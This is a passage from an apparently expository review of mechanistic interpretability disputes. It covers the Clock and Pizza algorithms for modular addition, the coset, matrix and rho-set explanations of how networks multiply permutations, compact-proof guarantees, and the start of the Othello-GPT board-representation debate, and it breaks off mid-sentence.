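Joshi and colleagues make a related point against purely pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen practice tasks. They argue that success on a practice task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real target. This applies to the head rule, since 96% precision in one population is compatible with many accounts of why the heads and the rule occur together.

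Causal evidence has the same weakness when it comes from too narrow a range of inputs. The flattening experiment was an intervention, and its effect on familiar strings did little to predict its effect on new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. It asks for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and neither camp's usual evidence guarantees this. Joshi and colleagues would agree about the narrow range, since they hold that an intervention establishes an effect only under the conditions tested.

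The disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. Li and colleagues are right that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. Such a feature may be enough for deciding which of several networks to trust, but not for changing what a network does. Nesting networks tend to have sign-matching heads, yet an engineer who strengthened those heads to get more nesting would probably get less.

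The 270 networks and their code are public, so researchers could compare the two approaches directly. They could locate the activations that hold the nesting depth in each network, apply counterfactual simulation, and test whether it predicts the answers to new strings better than the hierarchical heads do when the training setting is unfamiliar. If it did, supporters of the causal approach could claim that it predicts better as well as explains better.

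### Which rule, and by what means

The results settle which rule a network follows for the networks at the extremes. Those that accept all 1,000 new strings are not checking nesting, and the few that reject them all are not counting. The 18 first-symbol networks follow neither rule on these strings. The results only narrow the possibilities for the many networks with intermediate scores, which may be checking nesting with frequent mistakes or using different rules on different strings.

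How the nesting networks implement their rule is less clear. Violation-detecting heads probably contribute, and heads that behave as sign-matching on the new strings probably interfere. But a third of the networks that mostly reject the new strings have no hierarchical head on familiar strings, and earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check for balance with uniform attention. Nobody has yet traced the full computation in any of the 270 networks.

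## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small transformers learn the task perfectly, and researchers have described two algorithms they might use, called Clock and Pizza. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out where the two should behave differently and concluded that some networks use Clock and others use Pizza. Later researchers accept many of their measurements but dispute whether the two algorithms are really different mechanisms.

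### Numbers on a circle

The network receives two numbers, a and b, and produces a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. Most of the experiments below use p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

A network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of values that it learns during training. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which the embeddings settled into circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at

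(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 3 and p = 59, each number sits three places further around than the one before, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 20 and 39. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

### Multiplying or averaging

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* and described the Clock algorithm, which has three steps.

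1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles by multiplying sines and cosines: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare the resulting point with the position of each candidate c. This gives a logit of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part. Attention can perform it because a head multiplies each token's information by a weight that depends on the tokens.

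Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with constant ones. The network could then only add the two embeddings before its MLP layer, yet it still learned the task. They proposed that it uses the Pizza algorithm.

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b).
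4. Compare the result with each c. This gives a logit of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza. A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, and doubling its angle gives the same result for both sides. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute because their neurons apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

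### Where the predictions part

The two logit formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. For p = 59 and w = 2π/59, the factor is 1 when a = b, because the two points coincide. When a − b = 29, the points are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is almost at the centre and the factor is about 0.027. Under Clock, the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057, for every pair. Under Pizza, the difference is the same when a = b but shrinks to about 0.00015 when a − b = 29.

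A network with several circles can make up for this weakness, because each circle is weak for different pairs. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The Pizza formula gives these factors for them:

| a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
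| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

On inputs where one circle nearly fails, another still gives a usable answer, so accuracy on ordinary inputs can't distinguish Clock from Pizza. Distinguishing them requires examining the logits or removing some of the circles.

### Isolating one circle

Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle, left the rest of the network alone, and ran it on every pair of inputs a and b. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. In a network with learned attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b, as the Clock algorithm predicts. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

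Keeping three circles restored the constant-attention network's accuracy to either 91.4% or 99.7%; the paper reports both values. The learned-attention network reached 100% with three circles. Its isolated logits varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's last step, comparing the result with each c, is imperfect when only one circle remains.

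To classify many networks automatically, they defined two measures.

- Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to a small change in a's embedding and to the same change in b's. It is the average cosine similarity of the two responses, so 1 means that they are identical.
- Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if a − b determines the logit and near 1 if a − b makes no difference.

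The constant-attention network scored 0.99 on gradient symmetry and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, and the learned-attention network 0.33 and 0.85.

Distance irrelevance is more informative than gradient symmetry, because a constant-attention network adds the embeddings with nearly equal weights, which makes its gradients almost symmetric whatever its MLP layer does. Low symmetry does count against Pizza, but a pure Clock would score zero, not 0.33. In the exact Clock formula, the two gradients differ in direction by the angle w(a−b), so their similarity averages zero over all pairs.

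### From constant to learned attention

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention blended learned weights, in proportion α, with constant ones. Among one-layer networks of width 128 (the number of values in an embedding), those with low α had Pizza's signature and those with high α had Clock's, with a fairly clear boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the MLP layer becoming more capable as width increases, while each attention weight remains a single number.

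Extrapolating from this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with fully learned attention. After several tries they found one with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza network by their definition. Learned attention therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will use the Clock algorithm. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles using Clock and others using Pizza.

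These results cover only part of what the networks learned. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### Doubling an angle by numerical integration

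Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP layer doubles the angle by checking its output on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how it does so. In a constant-attention network, nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own preferred angle, or phase, φ. Its influence on the logits has a phase of 2φ. Summing over neurons with evenly spread phases approximates the integral

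∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

taken over a full circle. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. In the main network, which had 512 neurons and four frequencies, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used this account to prove a limit on the error without running the network on every pair. The proven limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%, but they are below the 100% at which a limit would say nothing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process as a majority vote, in which each neuron's contribution is biased and the biases cancel.

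Numerical integration doesn't compete with Pizza, because it explains how the network carries out Pizza's third step. But Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted this network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This is a problem for the test, because the network had constant attention and so could not have multiplied its inputs in attention.

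The discrepancy comes from a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. This signal adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest where Pizza is weakest. If this term were half the size of the main one, for example, the combined factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − ½ cos(w(a−b)), would stay between 0.5 and 0.75, and the dip at opposite points would disappear. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, Pizza fitted better again, at 0.99 against 0.85.

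Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same algebraic effect, but removing them from their network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The extra circles may have mattered less there because Zhong and colleagues set weight decay 200 times higher, which they think shrank these circles during training. In any case, the prediction about a − b relies on the auxiliary assumption that nothing else in the network fills the dip. Isolating a circle makes that assumption much safer because it also removes the doubled frequency.

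### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the answer's remainders on division by those numbers determine the answer. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13.

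Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a given circle. For example, 19, 39, 0, 20 and 40 form an approximate coset on the k = 3 circle. Each neuron in the first layer is active when the answer falls in a particular approximate coset. One circle leaves several candidates, and combining circles of different frequencies identifies the one common to all of them.

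This account makes its own prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough at modulus 59 for a 90% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by more than a tenth of the maximum logit. At modulus 5,900, nine are enough. In trained transformers, with either constant or learned attention, the number did grow roughly logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every architecture tested tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

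None of this contradicts the results from isolated circles. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and they say that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the features very differently. They also conjecture that the template extends to other groups, such as permutation groups.

### Comparing the geometry

A stronger claim followed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer hardly differ in their internal geometry either, and that Clock does not occur naturally. They start from the earlier finding that most first-layer neurons, before ReLU, compute approximately

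cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. They prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together represent a disc, the one that Pizza's midpoints fill. If the phases are independent, the neurons represent a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the positions of a and b separate. Clock would need a circle at this stage, and neither case produces one.

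They then examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance among the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a disc. Both networks' neurons were most active when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases were nearly equal with either kind of attention, but widely scattered when the network had no attention and received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added.

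Those networks without attention reveal a gap in the original test. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases adds correctly if it has enough neurons. Averaging over such phases gives a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock formula, although no part of the network multiplies sines and cosines. A logit that doesn't vary with a − b is therefore evidence against equal phases, but it doesn't prove that the network multiplies. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already found that their networks with end-to-end embeddings generally had very high distance irrelevance despite having no attention to multiply with, but left the reason as an open question.

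The geometric evidence also has gaps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure, but their table lists a "very strong difference" in gradient symmetry. They trained the learned-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight penalty of the constant-attention ones, and neither setup matched that of Zhong and colleagues, so the cause of the remaining difference is unclear. They also report that a few neurons in learned-attention networks contain a second-order term, and describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. This seems to be a small amount of the multiplication that Clock requires.

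A shared disc also does not explain why isolating a circle reduced performance at particular values of a − b only in the constant-attention network. With equal phases and a single frequency, the learned-attention network should have shown the same drop. Researchers could isolate circles in networks whose phases they have measured, first letting the attention weights vary and then holding them fixed. If the drop appeared only with fixed weights, attention would be compensating for what the disc lacks at those values of a − b.

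### Two mechanisms or two implementations

Whether Clock and Pizza are rival explanations depends on the level of description. Both place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies to single out the answer. The approximate Chinese Remainder account can be used to predict how many frequencies a network will need at a larger modulus, regardless of which algorithm the network uses. But that account is too general to predict which input pairs a network will get wrong when it has only one circle left. Clock and Pizza predict different errors in that case, so they are rivals at that level.

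*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, calls Clock and Pizza "specific instantiations of the same mechanism". It reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both architectures and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish how much each contributes in a particular network.

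The evidence settles the dispute in favour of Pizza for the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues isolated, with numerical integration explaining one of the algorithm's steps. The question is open again for learned attention, because the evidence for Clock relied on a signature that independent phases can also produce. Papers from 2026 still describe the matter differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* presents Pizza as a separate solution but credits later work with unifying the known algorithms, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* treats it as established that the network of Nanda and colleagues uses Clock.

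## Multiplying permutations: matrix products or cosets

A permutation is a rearrangement of a list, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Small networks can learn to multiply permutations of five items, but two teams that studied the same kind of network disagreed about how it does this. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that its neurons detect whether permutations belong to certain sets, called cosets. They supported this with interventions on 128 networks, but a third team then got similar results on networks to which the coset explanation cannot apply.

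### Permutations, cosets and matrices

The permutation 213 swaps the first two items of a list, turning 1 2 3 into 2 1 3, and 321 swaps the first and last. The product 213 × 321 means applying 321 first, which gives 3 2 1, and then 213, which gives 2 3 1. The opposite order gives 3 1 2, so order matters, unlike in modular addition. The six permutations of three items form a group called S3. The networks learned to multiply permutations in S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items, which has 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

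A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. In S3, the permutations 123 (which changes nothing) and 213 form a subgroup, because both leave item 3 in the last place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. If the subgroup's members act first, its cosets sort S3 by where item 3 ends up:

- last place: 123 and 213
- middle place: 132 and 231
- first place: 312 and 321

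If they act second, the cosets sort S3 by which item ends up last. Mathematicians call these two kinds left and right cosets.

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices gives the matrix of the product. The simplest one for S3 rearranges the rows of the identity matrix:

| Permutation | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
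| 321 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 213 × 321 = 231 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

None of these matrices changes a list of three equal numbers. Removing that direction leaves a representation by 2 × 2 matrices that is irreducible, meaning it can't be broken down further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, and two of them matter most here. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices in the same way. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

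### Two explanations of one hidden layer

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and produces a logit for each possible answer z. It has separate embeddings for x and y, and one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a value that depends on x to one that depends on y, then applies ReLU to the sum.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps, where ρ stands for a representation.

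1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. The output weights multiply ρ(xy) by the inverse of ρ(z), for every z, and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is highest for the identity matrix, which results when z = xy.

In the S5 network they studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. The loss is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(xy) raised it from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

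The evidence for matrix multiplication itself is weaker than this suggests. The step from neurons to logits is linear, so any network with these logits must carry the entries of ρ(xy) in its neurons, however it computed them. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander and colleagues describe the neurons individually. Suppose a neuron detects whether the product xy puts item 5 in the first place. It does if y moves item 5 to some place k and x then moves the contents of place k to the first place. The neuron receives these values:

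| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x, if it moves place k to the first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From y, if it moves item 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row sorts the 120 permutations into five cosets of 24. The two values cancel exactly when the places match, meaning item 5 ends up first. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, this neuron is inactive for 15 of the 25 combinations, although only five are matches. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed is active for the other ten mismatches. When either neuron is active, item 5 is not first, and the output weights favour answers that put it elsewhere. Enough of these neurons to cover the 25 combinations of item and place rule out every answer but the right one. Simpler neurons do the same for even and odd permutations.

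For every neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. They did the same for networks trained on permutations of six items. For more than 99% of neurons, sorting by cosets reduced the variance, usually to less than a millionth of its original size. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

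### What each explanation leaves out

The logits cannot distinguish these explanations. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of items it leaves in place. With 5 × 5 matrices, the trace in step 3 of the matrix explanation is therefore the number of places where z and xy agree. Counting the item-and-place cosets that contain both z and xy gives the same number. The trace in the standard representation is one less. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces.

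The explanations do differ about individual neurons. Under the matrix explanation, a neuron's input could be any weighted sum of matrix entries. The trace is one such sum, and in the standard representation it is largest only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. The matrix explanation therefore gives no reason to expect neurons to be constant on cosets, yet nearly all of them are.

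Conversely, the coset explanation doesn't account for why each of these neurons uses only one representation, since values that are constant on cosets usually mix several. Stander and colleagues report this and say they can't explain it.

### Interventions on 128 networks

Stander and colleagues then altered the S5 networks in ways for which their explanation implied particular results. The unaltered networks averaged 99.99% accuracy.

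- Swapping the two embeddings should ruin performance, because one stores right cosets and the other left cosets. Accuracy fell to 1%, about what guessing would give.
- Reversing the sign of both embeddings should do no harm, because sums of zero stay zero. Accuracy was 100%. Reversing only one should stop the values from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0% whichever one they reversed.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron can then detect every mismatch without a partner. The loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³.
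- Adding noise that pushes the sums upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes them downwards, because it activates neurons that ought to be silent. Accuracy was 88% with noise averaging +1 and 98% with noise averaging −1.

The swap and the sign reversals do not distinguish between the explanations. Swapping the embeddings should break any network that applies different weights to each. The sign results also follow from matrix multiplication, since (−A)(−B) = AB and (−A)B = −AB. Reversing one sign would negate every trace and give the right answer the lowest score.

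Stander and colleagues stress the absolute-value result, which they say the matrix explanation does not predict. That is true, but the matrix explanation doesn't predict the opposite either, because it doesn't specify what ReLU does. The same goes for the noise. Both results support the coset explanation, but less strongly than they would if they contradicted the matrix explanation.

### The same interventions where cosets cannot help

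In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53, as a negative control. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0. Each coset therefore contains either all 53 numbers or a single number, so a network can't use cosets to narrow down the answer.

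| Intervention | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Mod 53: accuracy | Mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
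| Noise averaging +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The main effects go in the same direction in both sets of networks, but the effect sizes are not comparable because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps and started from a much higher loss.

They also explain the absolute-value result without reference to cosets. ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2. The s/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons' contributions, so only the |s|/2 parts affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. This doubling should cut a small loss to about its square or less. For the modular networks, the square of 0.0711 is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. For the S5 networks, the square is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured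 loss.

The modular addition networks may be a weaker control than they appear, because McCracken and colleagues link the approximate cosets they describe in those networks to the cosets found in permutation networks. If they are right, the modular networks may resemble the S5 networks in the very property that the interventions tested. The results would then support a broader coset explanation, but not the one Stander and colleagues proposed, which requires exact subgroups. The algebra of the absolute value holds either way, so the absolute-value result remains weak evidence for cosets.

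### A third explanation that contains both patterns

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that accounts for both patterns. Some representations have a set of vectors that the matrices only permute, which they call a ρ-set. In S3, for example, the 2 × 2 matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle so that each corner lands where a corner was before. The standard representation of S5 has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

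They propose that the network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and v in the ρ-set, and that all these neurons share a fixed vector d. The logit for z is then

−Σ (u · ρ(z)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(x)d − d · ρ(y)v),

summed over all the pairs. (The sign representation has a cheaper circuit that needs only two neurons.)

This formula explains both earlier observations. The value u · ρ(x)d is a weighted sum of entries from one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. When x acts on u, the result is a vector in the set, and the value depends only on which one, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also prove that any set of values with both properties must have this form. For the input values of a single neuron, the new explanation is therefore equivalent to the two old observations combined. It also explains how a neuron's input and output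 weights are related and how the neurons work together.

For example, let the triangle's corners for S3 have length 1, and let d be a vector whose products with them are 1, 0 and −1. There are nine neurons, one for each pair of corners. The formula gives the right answer a logit of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 and the other three −1. The right answer has the highest logit because ReLU returns zero in the terms that would lower it. These values are the same for every x and y because the logit depends only on how z differs from xy.

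The new explanation also helps explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 and found that they learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard representation, whose matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for sign-standard has 10 and needs 100, most of the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues say that the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts how often networks learn each representation. This prediction fits well at the extremes, and no network learned the representation whose smallest set has 20 vectors. The fit is less convincing in the middle of the ranking, since Chughtai and colleagues describe three representations with smallest sets of 6, 10 and 12 vectors as about equally common.

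### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

After showing that the interventions could establish little, Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy, and it takes less computation than running the network on every input. The program that produces the proof works in four steps.

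1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the differences between the idealised and real networks could reduce this lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the differences between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 7. Then the real network also gives the right answer, even if nobody has run it on that input. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it usually produces a weak one because the idealised network is too different from the real one.

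Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tested them on every input, finding an average accuracy of 100%. The lower bound on accuracy that they could prove from the coset explanation was 0% for every network. Its idealised networks scored the right answers highest, but the margin was always smaller than the possible difference between the idealised and real networks. Leaving out a bias term that the coset explanation does not mention did not change this result. The matrix explanation gave no useful bound either, because it does not specify what the ReLU neurons compute.

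With ρ-sets, the guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and close to 0% for the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45% of the networks departed from their explanation in one of two ways. In some, the vector d varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Others were missing some of the pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as in modular addition.

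For the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Multiplying 91.7% by 0.55 gives 50.4%, so the other networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The 91.7% is a weaker test than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues identified the two faults by investigating networks with poor guarantees. But they defined the faults by the weights, and those definitions don't ensure that networks without the faults have good guarantees.

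The method also saved little time at this scale. Producing a guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and the 0.75 seconds excludes the time spent finding the ρ-sets. The advantage should grow for larger groups, since the method's running time rises with the square of the group's size instead of its cube. The explanation covered fewer of the networks trained on some other groups, failing for 48% of those trained on permutations of four items and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

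Wu and colleagues warn that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. They had to translate an informal explanation into a precise calculation, and their calculation may have assumed the worst case more often than necessary. The 0% guarantee for cosets therefore doesn't show that Stander and colleagues were wrong about what the neurons detect. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined did have neurons with constant values on cosets. The guarantee shows that this fact, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, is not enough to explain why the network gets the right answers.

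Compact proofs complement interventions. If the network doesn't respond to an intervention as an explanation predicts, that can be strong evidence against the explanation, but a correct prediction may be only weak evidence for it, as the modular networks showed. A high guarantee from a compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, though a low one may be due to a clumsy proof.

### Why each neuron uses one representation

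Later work supports part of the combined explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that when such networks are trained on any finite group, from almost any random starting point, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image where the two differ. This is the pattern that Stander and colleagues could not explain. The theorem also implies that a neuron's weights take a particularly simple form and that its output weights are proportional to a product of its input weights. Wu and colleagues had measured both properties in trained networks.

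The proof covers neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, and it uses an approximation that holds while the logits are small. It does not require the weights to come from a ρ-set, so it does not explain why neurons have constant values on cosets. Networks with squaring neurons may not share that pattern, and measuring coset concentration in them would show whether the pattern depends on ReLU.

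In the 55% of S5 networks that fit the ρ-set explanation, Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron uses one representation, and Stander and colleagues were right that its values follow cosets. Neither explanation described how the neurons produce the answer together. In the other 45%, the neurons show both patterns, but how they combine to give the right answer is still unknown.

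## Othello-GPT: how a network stores the board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the network tracks the board at all, in what form it stores the board, and whether it works out the board with one coherent procedure or many local rules. Experiments that edited the stored board largely settled the first two disputes, but the third is still going on.

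In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but the network's input is only the list of squares where players put new discs, without the rules, the colours or the layout of the board.

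The network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on most of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic network, 5.17% for the championship network, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

### A stored board or statistics about moves

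A network that had memorised enough games could do this without representing the board. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%. This rules out memorisation, but the network might still have learned a long list of correlations between moves, often called surface statistics, without representing the board.

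They trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer networks, misread 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the synthetic network, compared with about 25% in an untrained network. They then edited the stored board to check whether the network uses it.

1. They chose a position from a game and one square to change.
2. They adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe reported the altered board.
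3. They let the network compute its next layer, which partly undid the change because it also draws on earlier, unedited activations. They then adjusted the activations again, and continued in this way to the last layer.
4. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

The rival explanations differ most clearly in their predictions for boards that no legal game can reach. No list of moves leads to such a board, so correlations between moves give no reason to expect correct predictions there. A network that works out legal moves from a stored board should still predict them correctly. On 1,000 reachable boards, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 unreachable boards, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

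Li and colleagues slightly overstate how far the unreachable boards are from the training data, since each is one disc away from a real position. The scoring also takes the number of legal moves as given, so it tests how well the network ranks squares but not how many it would predict as legal. The surface-statistics explanation still fails, because the network's predictions changed to match a disc that no move had placed. This settles the dispute for the synthetic network, whose predictions depend on a stored board. The championship network's board is much less accurate. The best probe misread 9.4% of its squares, or about six per board.

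### Black and white, or mine and yours

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, did poorly on the same task. They misclassified at least 20.4% of board squares when applied to the synthetic network, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, proposed that the probes had been looking for the wrong variable. In their account, the network records whether a disc is "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player whose turn is next, or "yours". A disc's colour then depends on two things:

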